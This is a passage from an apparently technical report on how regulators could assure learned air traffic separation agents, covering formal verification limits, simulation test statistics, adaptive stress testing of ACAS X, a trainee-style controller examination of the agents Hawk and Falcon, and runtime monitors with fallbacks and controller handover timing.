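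The proof needs an explicit limit on how long an instruction can go unheard. Without one, no policy could be proved safe for two aircraft already on a collision course. The applicant might assume that a repeated instruction gets through within 30 seconds, during which airliners meeting head-on would get 7.5 miles closer. The applicant would have to support that assumption with evidence from real radio traffic.

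Reachability analysis also gives a one-in-a-million error the same weight as a common one. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) aims to calculate probabilities for networks similar to those in VerticalCAS. A probability would be easier to compare with a tolerable failure rate, but the applicant would need good evidence of how often each kind of error occurs.

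### The largest cases so far

No proof published in 2025 or 2026 appears to cover a learned agent separating several aircraft in controlled airspace. The largest published analysis of learned collision avoidance appears to be by Dong and colleagues (2024), who used ten agents to show that the calculation scales. They report verifying collision-free behaviour only for a single pair of agents, trained to imitate a standard avoidance algorithm. Their agents also move according to simple linear equations, which leave out much of how an airliner flies.

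More recent work on groups of aircraft offers weaker guarantees. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, flew eight drones outdoors, each broadcasting the positions it could reach in the next four seconds. A drone took about half a second to check for overlaps, most of it spent on radio communication. The method checks for collisions during flight and does not prove anything in advance about a learned policy. Four seconds is also a short window for airliners, which would close by only a mile in that time if they met head-on.

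*GURU* (2026) describes simulations with 200 interacting aircraft and learned policies, but its local controller weighs separation against other goals. As a result, the share of simulations with a collision can rise even as the aircraft get better at their missions. *GURU* calls this the current limit of verification in that application and says the next step is to make separation a hard constraint with an independent check.

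Better tools alone may not close the gap soon. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison of verification methods for aircraft collision avoidance in which none was both scalable and complete (able to settle every case). Conventional algorithms are easier to verify. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) mentions that Galdino and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof of an air traffic control algorithm that resolves conflicts and returns aircraft to their routes. An applicant might be able to build an envelope from such a proof, but would still have to extend it to a full sector.

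For now, an applicant could realistically aim to prove that the agent keeps one pair of aircraft inside an envelope, for stated speeds, delays and types of encounter. In a busy sector, checking a single instruction is much easier than proving that the agent will never give a bad one, because the positions of all the aircraft are known at the time of the check and an instruction to one of 20 aircraft affects only 19 of the 190 pairs.

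## Testing in simulation and by the trainee controller's examination

No published proof covers a learned agent controlling a full sector, so an applicant has to estimate the agent's failure rate from tests. A simulator can produce far more hours of traffic than anyone could watch in a control room. Instructors can also use the simulator to judge the agent's technique, by giving it the examination that trainee controllers take.

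### How many hours without a failure

Suppose the agent fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per flight hour. The chance of seeing no failures in $T$ flight hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, testers need a failure-free run so long that an agent failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

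Showing that a system meets ICAO's target of 5 fatal accidents in a billion flight hours therefore takes 600 million failure-free flight hours. The world's jet airliners together fly a little over 75 million hours a year (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*), so they would need about eight years to fly that many. Showing that it meets the illustrative limit of 5 unresolved conflicts in 100,000 flight hours takes only 60,000 failure-free hours.

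Flight hours are counted per aircraft, so a simulator running 20 aircraft at 1,000 times real speed produces 20,000 flight hours every hour. Pepper and colleagues report that the Bluebird digital twin runs more slowly, at about 50 times real speed for a single sector, 10 times for all the airspace that the London centre controls, and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios. Testers could still reach the equivalent of 1,000 times real speed by running 20 copies of a single sector at once.

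| Rate to demonstrate, per flight hour | Failure-free flight hours | Time at 1,000 times real speed | Time at 50 times real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in a billion | 600 million | 3.4 years | 68 years |
| 1 in 5.4 million (strictest limit for unresolved conflicts) | 16 million | 34 days | 1.8 years |
| 5 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 3 hours | 2.5 days |

Software engineers have long known about this problem with conventional programs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims about reliability.

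Published tests of learned agents are much smaller than even the test in the last row of the table. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) reports just over 10,000 simulated encounters with one other aircraft, of which the agent resolved 98 per cent. If the agent had resolved them all, a test of that size would have shown a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, which meets a limit of 1 in 2,000 conflicts. The actual failure rate was about 40 times that limit. In most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable, and the researchers say the agent needs a separate safety layer. An applicant should be able to discount such cases only if the operational design domain excluded them before the test.

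A 95 per cent confidence level means that an agent at the limit would fail the test 95 per cent of the time, not that the agent being tested has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. Suppose engineers train 20 versions of an agent, all exactly at the limit. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. A regulator should ask how many versions the applicant tried, and require a fresh test of the version it chose.

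A planned test of about 95,000 flight hours could allow one failure and still support the limit of 5 in 100,000. But if the engineers retrain the agent to remove the fault, they have to restart the test.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

An applicant may already have proofs and other evidence that the agent is safe. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, combine such evidence with test results using a cautious form of Bayesian statistics. Before the test, the assessor states only how confident they are that the system meets a stricter goal. The method then assumes the least favourable case that fits this statement.

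The ordinary calculation requires a self-driving car to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than a human driver. The distance falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human, and rises to 476 million if the assessor is only 10 per cent confident of this.

The same formula applies to a separation agent. If the limit is 5 in 100,000 and an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the agent is 100 times better than that, the required test falls from 60,000 flight hours to about 15,000. If the assessor is only 10 per cent confident, it rises to about 104,000.

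But the applicant has to justify the 90 per cent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and counting how many proved free of safety faults after long operation. Learned separation agents have no service history. Zhao and colleagues instead base the high confidence in their example on simple backup systems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. An applicant with such a backup could make a similar argument, but only for the network and the backup together.

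### What the arithmetic assumes

All these figures depend on representative traffic, independent encounters and a faithful simulator. Suppose thunderstorms close half the sector in 1 per cent of flight hours, and the agent fails once every 100 of those hours. Its overall rate is then one failure in 10,000 hours, twice the limit of 5 in 100,000. If the scenario generator never produces thunderstorms, the agent could pass a million-hour test without a failure. Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and airspace incursions to future work, so a long run in the current twin would not show how an agent handles them.

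Testers could also produce 60,000 hours by replaying ten days of recorded traffic with small random changes. If every ten of those hours contain only as much new information as one independent hour, the test counts as only 6,000 independent hours and supports a limit of 5 in 10,000. Failures can be related too. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor needs to do more testing after several failures in a row than after the same number of scattered ones.

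Running more simulations cannot correct an error in the simulator, because every run repeats it. The developers of ACAS X checked their simulator with real aircraft. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that they flew 279 scripted encounters in two series of flight tests, then corrected both the simulation tools and the system. The developers did not treat these flights as a demonstration of safety, which would have required far more encounters.

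### Testing encounters instead of hours

Most flight hours contain no conflict, so simulating every hour is mostly wasted effort. If a conflict occurs once every ten flight hours, 60,000 flight hours contain 6,000 conflicts. Simulating only those conflicts, for ten minutes each with two aircraft, takes 2,000 flight hours.

Testers need realistic conflicts to simulate, which collision avoidance researchers generate from encounter models. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe models built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of each model draws the starting positions, heights and speeds of two aircraft. Another draws their changes in speed, climb and heading from one moment to the next. Both parts include the dependencies between quantities, so higher aircraft, for example, tend to fly faster.

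Researchers have used these models to compare collision avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites a set of 75 million simulated encounters in which aircraft with the older system, TCAS, had a near mid-air collision in 4.4 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 3.6 for aircraft with ACAS X.

A separation agent would need a different traffic model from a collision avoidance system. Radar tracks show the traffic that a collision avoidance system faces, because controllers have already removed most of the conflicts. The agent would have to resolve those conflicts itself. Developers could estimate them by simulating the flight plans with no controller, but they would have little real data to check the result against.

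Tests that start with a conflict also miss any conflict that the agent creates in quiet traffic, for example by turning an airliner towards another aircraft. The applicant therefore also needs to run some long simulations of ordinary traffic.

### Importance sampling

Some failures are too rare to appear even in thousands of conflicts. Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If testers draw $n$ conflicts, the estimated failure rate is

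$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if the agent fails in conflict $i$ and 0 if it does not, $p(x_i)$ is the probability of that conflict in real traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test.

Suppose a pilot responds very slowly in 1 of every 10,000 conflicts, and the agent loses separation in 1 of every 50 of those conflicts. The true failure rate is 2 in a million conflicts. An ordinary test of 10,000 conflicts would include about one slow pilot and almost certainly no failures.

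Now suppose the testers simulate 10,000 conflicts and make half the pilots slow. They see about 100 failures among the 5,000 slow responses, so the agent fails in 1 per cent of the conflicts. Slow responses are 5,000 times as common in the test as in real traffic, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The corrected total is 0.02 failures in 10,000 conflicts, or 2 in a million, which is the true rate. An ordinary test would need about 50 million conflicts to produce 100 failures.

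The correction depends on knowing how often pilots really are slow. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low.

Testers can also concentrate on the wrong condition. Suppose a second fault causes the agent to fail in 1 of every 100,000 conflicts where the pilot responds promptly. With only 5,000 prompt responses, the test has a 95 per cent chance of missing this fault. The testers would then report about 2 failures in a million when the true rate is 12 in a million, and their results would show no sign of the error. Katz, Moss and colleagues say that choosing a suitable sampling distribution can be difficult. They describe the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the distribution over several rounds, but this method can also miss a fault if none of the early samples come close to triggering it.

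### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues train a second program to make the system fail. At each step of a simulated encounter, this adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a pilot's sudden climb. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to } s_T\in E$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $x_t$ is the disturbance, and $E$ is the set of failures. The adversary is trained by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward for a failure, a penalty for every foot by which the aircraft miss each other, and a penalty for unlikely disturbances. Without the last penalty, it could make a pilot dive at the other aircraft, which would reveal little about the system.

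The adversary does not need access to the system's internal workings. In the ACAS X tests it chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators because, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the simulator was too complicated to control every part directly. This method would suit a regulator who received a separation agent as a program whose code could not be inspected.

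Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. The simulated pilots followed every advisory exactly, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. Their adversarial search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none.

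In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The pilot then followed an advisory to climb, although their aircraft was now below the other one, and ACAS X reversed the advisory too late. In some of the encounters with three aircraft, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three flew at the same vertical rate as they converged. The developers already knew of this flaw, which arises because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so a proof that considered only two aircraft would not have revealed it.

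Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, looking for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 failures of ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoided. Engineers could use this method to look for conflicts that a retrained separation agent fails to resolve but its predecessor resolved.

Adaptive stress testing also works on the flight-path forecasting software that a separation agent depends on. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that it found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with.

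The adversary tried up to 2,000 sequences from each starting position and kept the one with the best score, so its 18 failures in 100 do not mean that ACAS X fails 18 per cent of the time. When researchers drew about 6 million encounters at random from the same encounter model, a later prototype had a near mid-air collision in 1.7 of every 10,000. To estimate a failure rate from the search, testers would have to know how much more often it produced each sequence than real traffic would, and weight the failures accordingly. This is hard to work out when the adversary keeps changing how it chooses sequences. Testers can instead use the failures it finds to choose a fixed sampling distribution, then draw new encounters from it for importance sampling.

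Lee and colleagues give a likelihood for each failure, such as $5.3\times10^{-18}$ for the encounter with the late reversal. This is a probability density for one exact sequence. It helps to rank similar failures, but it is not the chance per flight hour of that kind of failure. A search that finds no failures is also inconclusive, because the adversary may have missed one.

### Machine Basic Training

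A simulator can count losses of separation, but instructors assess trainees on much more than that. Project Bluebird therefore adapted NATS's first course for trainees into Machine Basic Training.

The original course lasts five months. Trainees study law, weather, aircraft performance and radio procedure in the classroom, and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises set in a fictional sector called Medway. A member of staff plays the pilots. The syllabus has a legal basis in UK Regulation 2015/340, which the CAA sets out as training objectives in CAP 794. NATS assesses 39 objectives through practical exercises.

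Carvell and colleagues spent a year holding workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which parts an agent should attempt:

| Competency | What instructors look for | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Separation that is both maintained and ensured | In scope |
| Controlling | Accurate headings, timely climbs and descents, allowance for aircraft performance | In scope |
| Planning | Early plans that take future traffic into account | In scope |
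| Coordination | Timely agreements with neighbouring sectors, and aircraft that leave as agreed | In scope, but with the agreements fixed in advance |
| Communication | Correct phrases and good management of the radio frequency | Mostly out of scope |
| Human factors | Attitude to training and resilience after mistakes | Out of scope |

The agent sends its instructions as text, and the twin lets it send several at once. On a real frequency only one person can speak at a time, so an agent could do well in the examination with a plan that a controller would not have time to read out. The researchers can also turn off the simulated wind for agents that cannot handle it, so a regulator should ask whether they did.

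Developers may use the practice exercises as often as they like but, like trainees, cannot see the examination exercises beforehand. The agent controls three simulations of 30 minutes each. An instructor watches each run and writes a report that grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then considers all the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The assessor has no fixed pass mark and may excuse a small, isolated error but not a pattern of them. To pass, the candidate must be satisfactory in every competency.

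### Whether instructors agree

These grades are useful only if different instructors give similar ones. Carvell and colleagues collected 19 runs of about 30 minutes, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each run independently. The average Spearman correlation between two instructors' rankings of the runs was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

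When the researchers shuffled the grades at random, agreement fell well below these values, so chance does not explain them. Instructors also graded agents about as consistently as they graded people. This matters because a machine's unfamiliar technique might have been harder to judge.

The two figures are almost the same measurement on different scales, since with seven instructors a Kendall's W of 0.64 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.58. They should not be counted as separate evidence. The agreement is only moderate for a safety decision. By a standard formula for combining judges, averaging the grades of three instructors would raise the reliability from 0.59 to about 0.81, and averaging seven would raise it to about 0.91. A regulator that relied on the examination could reasonably ask for at least three instructors per run.

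### How Hawk and Falcon did

Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, have taken the examination. Hawk is rule-based. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels, and adjusts them with an optimisation algorithm until the paths are safe and efficient. Both took the examination in January 2025, and a revised Hawk took it again in August. Carvell and colleagues give no August grades for Falcon.

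| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well in coordination because its algorithm treats the agreed exit conditions as a constraint. In January, Hawk let three aircraft leave the sector at the wrong level, one of them far enough from the agreed level to involve two other sectors. Its developers changed the rules so that it would detect conflicts sooner and position aircraft early. In August, all of Hawk's aircraft left at the agreed level.

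Hawk's improvement shows that the written reports help developers, but the reports also make the examination less useful as a hidden test. If both rounds used the same three exercises, the developers revised Hawk after reading detailed criticism of its performance on those exercises. An assessor should ask for exercises that the developers have never received comments on.

Neither agent passed in safety, although the assessor's comments record no loss of separation by either. Falcon failed to ensure separation in several situations. Hawk failed to do so six times and also gave one unsafe instruction, apparently adding the headings that made it safe only afterwards. Three half-hour runs are far too short to estimate the rate of losses reliably. With 20 aircraft in each, they would total 30 flight hours, and no losses in that time is compatible with a rate of one per 10 flight hours.

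Pepper and colleagues say the project has developed five mature agents, including some that use reinforcement learning, but they report examination results only for Hawk and Falcon, neither of which is a learned agent. Carvell and colleagues plan to test other agents when they are ready. The results so far show that instructors can grade a machine, but not how well a neural network would perform in the examination.

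### Whether a pass would mean the same for a machine

Carvell and colleagues argue that good controlling is too complex to reduce to numerical measures, so experts have to watch the agent at work. Hawk's results support their argument. The examination also tests a much more realistic version of the job than most academic experiments do, and it lets researchers judge very different agents by the same standard.

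Failing the examination means much the same for a machine as for a person, because an agent that leaves aircraft dependent on its next instruction is unsafe however it chooses its instructions. A pass is harder to interpret, because the assessor sees 90 minutes of work and has to infer what the candidate would do the rest of the time.

When assessing a trainee, the assessor can rely on much other knowledge. The trainee has passed written and oral examinations, and instructors have watched them in about 30 exercises. Many earlier trainees have taken the same course, so NATS can see how well its results predict later performance. People also share an understanding of the physical world, so a trainee who can separate two aircraft flying north and east could also separate them if they were flying south and west, whereas a network trained mainly on northbound and eastbound traffic might not be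 able to.

A person who passes the basic course goes on to more advanced training and is not yet licensed to control live traffic. A learned agent that passed would likewise have shown only that it was worth testing further. Carvell and colleagues claim no more than this, and they intend to discuss more formal assurance with the regulator.

In one respect, the examination could reveal more about a machine than about a trainee. A trainee may perform differently when tired or nervous, whereas a deterministic agent with frozen weights will always respond to the same exercise in the same way. Testers would learn nothing from repeating the exercise unchanged, but they can vary it as often as they like, for example by rotating the sector, moving every aircraft two miles, swapping the aircraft types or delaying a pilot's response. At 50 times real speed, a 30-minute run takes 36 seconds, so 1,000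 variations would take ten hours on one computer.

Instructors would need 500 hours to watch all of those runs. Software could check every instruction for ensured separation and pass the worst cases to the instructors, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because the software can find only the kinds of fault its designers anticipated.

Varying the exercises could also replace some of the written papers. A trainee learns in the classroom that a heavily loaded aircraft climbs slowly. To test whether an agent allows for this, testers can repeat an exercise with a heavier aircraft and check whether the agent leaves more room for the climb.

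## Monitoring the agent in operation and falling back safely

An agent could pass the trainee's examination and 60,000 hours of simulation and still give a dangerous instruction in traffic that no tester thought of. Engineers can limit the harm with a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the agent while it works and can block or replace its output. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 design called the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the system, and a simple, verified one takes over when the system gets close to an unsafe state.

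With this design, the applicant has to prove much less about the network, because any mistake it makes is acceptable as long as the monitor detects it in time and the fallback works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified.

### The aviation standard

ASTM, an American standards organisation, first published a standard for this design, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM (2026) still lists in its volume for May. The committee wrote the standard with drones in mind but says that it may also apply to aviation ground systems, so an applicant for a separation agent would have to agree its use with the regulator.

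| Part in the standard | What it does | Example in a separation system |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work | The learned agent |
| Input manager | Rejects invalid or inconsistent data | Compares an aircraft's reported speed with the distance it covered between radar updates |
| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that will become unsafe | Forecasts the aircraft's paths and checks them for conflicts |
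| Switch | Passes on the output of exactly one source | Blocks the agent's instruction and sends the fallback's |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system safe | A verified conflict-resolution algorithm, or a controller |

The designer sets two limits. The system has failed if it crosses the outer one, which in en-route airspace would be the separation minimum. The inner limit triggers the fallback and has to leave enough time for the whole recovery, from the radar data to the end of the manoeuvre.

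The designer must also work out where the protection exists:

$$D_{\text{covered}}=\Bigl(\bigcup_i D_{\text{recovery},i}\Bigr)\cap\Bigl(\bigcup_j D_{\text{monitor},j}\Bigr)$$

Each $D$ is a set of situations in which engineers have shown that a fallback or a monitor works. If the monitor works with up to 20 aircraft but the fallback only with up to 12, the agent may control no more than 12.

Nagarajan and colleagues say that the monitor, switch and fallback need the assurance level that the agent's job would require. If that level is SWAL 1, the applicant needs a SWAL 1 fallback that can resolve every conflict the agent might leave behind, which is close to a complete automatic controller. The fallback can be less efficient than the agent. For example, it might send aircraft on long detours, which would be unacceptable if the fallback ran all day but harmless if it ran once a month.

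In Europe, a monitor may not be enough to get the agent accepted, because EASA's guidance still excludes supervised learning from SWAL 1 and 2. An applicant should ask EASA early how much credit it would give for a verified monitor. ASTM also warns designers not to use the architecture to make up for a badly designed complex function.

### Recognising unfamiliar traffic

The simplest monitor checks each quantity against the range in the operational design domain, such as the number of aircraft or the strength of the wind. This misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Engineers can look for those by measuring how far a situation $x$ is from the average of the traffic they tested:

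$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the quantities vary together. Suppose higher aircraft tend to fly faster, with a correlation of 0.8 between height and speed. An aircraft two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. An equally high aircraft flying two standard deviations slower than average has a distance of 6.3. An alarm set at 4 would flag only the slow aircraft, while separate range checks on height and speed would treat the two alike.

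The monitor needs its own list of quantities to track, including any that the network does not receive, such as speed for the Bluebird agent. Engineers should calculate their average and covariance from tests of the finished policy, not from its training data.

An alarm of this kind means that the tests provide little evidence about how the agent will perform in the situation, though its instruction may still be sound. Familiar traffic does not guarantee a good instruction either, because a network can have faults inside its domain. The timing of the handover also matters, because if the agent's limit is 15 aircraft and it hands over when the sixteenth arrives, the controller takes over the sector at its busiest. The monitor should use flight plans to predict the overload and stop further aircraft from entering.

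### Asking the same network several times

Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, tried to make a learned agent safer in unfamiliar situations without retraining it. The agent has to keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart by changing only their speeds. The researchers trained it on one simple route layout and tested it on three others.

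The safety module makes five copies of each situation and adds random noise of up to 10 per cent of each input's range, to represent errors in the data. It runs the network five times on each copy, each time switching off a random 20 per cent of the units in two layers. This technique, called dropout, shows how much the answer depends on particular units. The module draws one action from the five results for each copy, then takes a majority vote across the copies.

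The scores are the average number of aircraft that crossed the sector without losing separation:

| Layout | Network alone | With noise | With dropout | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

The module helped most in dense traffic, where the score in layout C rose from 18.80 to 29.20. In light traffic, the score in layout B rose only from 27.40 to 27.83.

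If each simulation had 30 aircraft, as the perfect score suggests, about five aircraft still lost separation in layout D with the full module. Noise or dropout alone did better than the two combined in layouts C and D. Guo and colleagues report averaging 50 simulations, but 50 whole numbers cannot average 27.21, so a regulator should ask for the raw results.

The module has no independent monitor and no fallback. All the votes come from the same network, so if it never learned to allow for a slow aircraft ahead, all the votes will probably be wrong. The module also draws random numbers, which the recorder would have to store for investigators. An applicant might do better to use the vote as a warning, sending any instruction that wins by only three votes to two for a stricter independent check.

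### Checking instructions against a forecast

A separation monitor has to predict conflicts minutes ahead. Two airliners 30 miles apart and flying head-on toward each other will still be 28.5 miles apart at the next radar update, so a monitor that checked only that far ahead would detect no conflict. The monitor should forecast the paths aircraft would take under the agent's instruction, allowing for wind, climb rate and slow pilot responses, and block the instruction if any pair could lose separation. It must run the same check when the agent gives no instruction, because failing to act can be just as dangerous.

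*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) outlines this kind of check for Agent Mallard, which is rule-based rather than learned. Mallard tries each manoeuvre in a digital twin with different winds, pilot responses and losses of communication before committing to it. Engineers could put a similar check behind a neural network, but they would need many simulated futures. If 100 random futures contain no loss of separation, the true chance of one could still be about 3 per cent. A monitor that uses fixed limits for each error avoids this problem, but it will block more sound instructions.

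Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, show how a filter with too short a view can fail. They simulated about 65 delivery drones whose satellite positions could be wrong by up to 60 metres. The drones adjust their speed once a second to stay 100 metres apart. The filter assumes the worst positions and speeds consistent with the data, then calculates a safety margin for each pair:

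$$h=\|r\|^2-100^2+\alpha\,(r\cdot v)$$

Here $r$ is the relative position in metres, $v$ is the relative velocity, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily a fast approach counts. The filter allows an action only if $h$ one second later will be at least 80 per cent of its current value. For two drones meeting head-on at 20 metres a second each, with accurate positions and $\alpha$ at 5 seconds, the filter would first reject an action when they were about 530 metres apart, or 13 seconds from meeting.

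The filter barely changed the number of near mid-air collisions, defined in this experiment as passes within 100 metres. Zongo and Wei conclude that its one-second view disrupted sequences of speed changes that the agent had learned. They add that such a filter can still offer a formal guarantee that does not depend on the network. A regulator should examine that guarantee closely, because the near collisions continued even though the filter nearly always found an action that satisfied its condition.

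Giving the network the worst-case positions and speeds and letting it choose the action worked better. Near collisions fell from an average of 0.24 per simulation to 0.02. When the satellite data was accurate, they rose from 0.02 to 0.08, but that is 2 versus 8 near collisions in 100 simulations, a difference that could be due to chance. This method still relies on the network to respond correctly, so it also needs an independent check on the network's output.

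Training the agent with its filter switched on may reduce the disruption. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) found that, in simulations with several agents, policies trained this way consistently outperformed those trained without the filter. However, the agent may learn to depend on the filter, so testers should also measure how often it fails with the filter switched off.

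### When the monitor makes the same mistake

Suppose the agent tells an airliner to climb across another's path because its forecasting software assumes a climb rate of 2,000 feet a minute, but the airliner is heavy and can climb at only 1,000. A monitor that uses the same software will approve the instruction.

A small overlap between the agent's failures and the monitor's can remove most of the monitor's benefit. Suppose the agent fails in 1 of every 1,000 conflicts and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those failures. If the two fail independently, both fail in 1 conflict in 100,000. But if a tenth of the agent's failures come from a forecast that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of these, both fail in about 1 conflict in 9,200, or about 11 times as often.

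*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors because ordinary redundancy does not protect against shared design faults. The nuclear industry has had the same experience with digital control systems, where its main common-cause concern, according to *GURU*, is software faults that exist in every identical copy. For the heavy airliner, the monitor could use the climb rate measured by radar instead of the one in the performance model. That would not help if the radar data were wrong, so engineers have to look for everything the agent and the monitor share.

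### Falling back on a table of answers

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues designed a collision avoidance monitor that needs no forecast. They replaced the large ACAS Xu table with neural networks but kept the parts of the table that the networks might not match.

They found those parts before flight by dividing the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes. In each box, verifiers compared every advisory the network could give with those in the table. If the network could give one the table would not, the box went on a list. During flight, a small program finds the current box and uses the table if that box is on the list. The list takes up about a tenth as much memory as the networks.

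A fast verifier settled most of the boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower ones needed 48 to 63 hours for the rest. The verification covers only aircraft at the same height, flying at 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues say those speeds are the worst case most of the time, so some encounters remain unproved. Allowing both speeds to vary would give about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many.

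A separation agent has no such table, so a developer could instead compare the network with a verified conflict-resolution algorithm. This would probably work only for isolated pairs of aircraft, because a full sector would need far too many boxes.

### A fallback for aircraft that cannot stop

A car can often fall back to braking and waiting, whereas airliners have to keep moving. They can circle in a holding pattern, but this takes up airspace several miles wide and may put them in the way of other traffic.

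The fallback can also cause a new conflict, so the monitor has to check the escape route against all nearby traffic in advance. It should approve an instruction only if a safe escape route would remain afterwards. In tests with road vehicles, *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) found that only filters with a backup manoeuvre avoided every collision.

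Ensured separation is the simplest backup. If every instruction leaves all aircraft on paths that stay apart for ten minutes, the monitor can switch the agent off without sending further instructions. The controller then has ten minutes to take over, provided the forecast was right and no new aircraft enter the airspace. A monitor that waits for a predicted loss of separation leaves the controller much less time.

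ASTM requires exactly one source of output at all times and advises designers to prevent frequent switching between sources. If a controller takes over two aircraft while the agent keeps the rest, the agent might turn a nearby aircraft into their path. It should leave nearby aircraft alone until the controller hands the pair back. To prevent repeated switching, the monitor could take over when the forecast distance between aircraft falls below 6 miles, and return control only after that distance has stayed above 8 miles for a minute.

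### Handing over to the controller

Suppose the monitor detects a missed conflict between two airliners flying head-on, 30 miles apart. At a closing speed of 900 knots, they will breach the 5-mile minimum in 100 seconds. The controller has less time than that to act, because the manoeuvre must start early enough to keep them separated.

An airliner at 450 knots, banked at 25 degrees, turns about 1.1 degrees a second, so a 30-degree turn takes 27 seconds. The deadlines below include the sideways distance gained during the turn, so they are slightly later than under the rule that the turn must be finished with the aircraft 19.3 miles apart.

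| Manoeuvre by one aircraft | Latest start | Time left when 30 miles apart |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 30 degrees | 22.7 miles apart | 29 seconds |
| Turn 60 degrees | 16.7 miles apart | 53 seconds |
| Climb 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute | 12.5 miles apart | 70 seconds |

Turning further than 60 degrees gains almost nothing, because the aircraft meet before the turn has much more effect.

The times in the next table are assumptions, and an applicant should replace them with measurements from its own control room:

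| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The radar updates and the alarm sounds | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| The controller notices and finds the two aircraft | 5 seconds | 11 seconds |
| The controller chooses a manoeuvre clear of other traffic | 20 seconds | 31 seconds |
| The controller speaks the instruction | 8 seconds | 39 seconds |
| The pilot reads it back and starts the manoeuvre | 10 seconds | 49 seconds |

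After 49 seconds, a 30-degree turn is 20 seconds too late, and the aircraft would pass about 3.7 miles apart. A 60-degree turn works with 4 seconds to spare. If another transmission blocks the call and delays it by 10 seconds, only the climb still works, and it requires a free level above and an aircraft that can climb quickly. At 1,000 feet a minute, the climb would have to start within 40 seconds.

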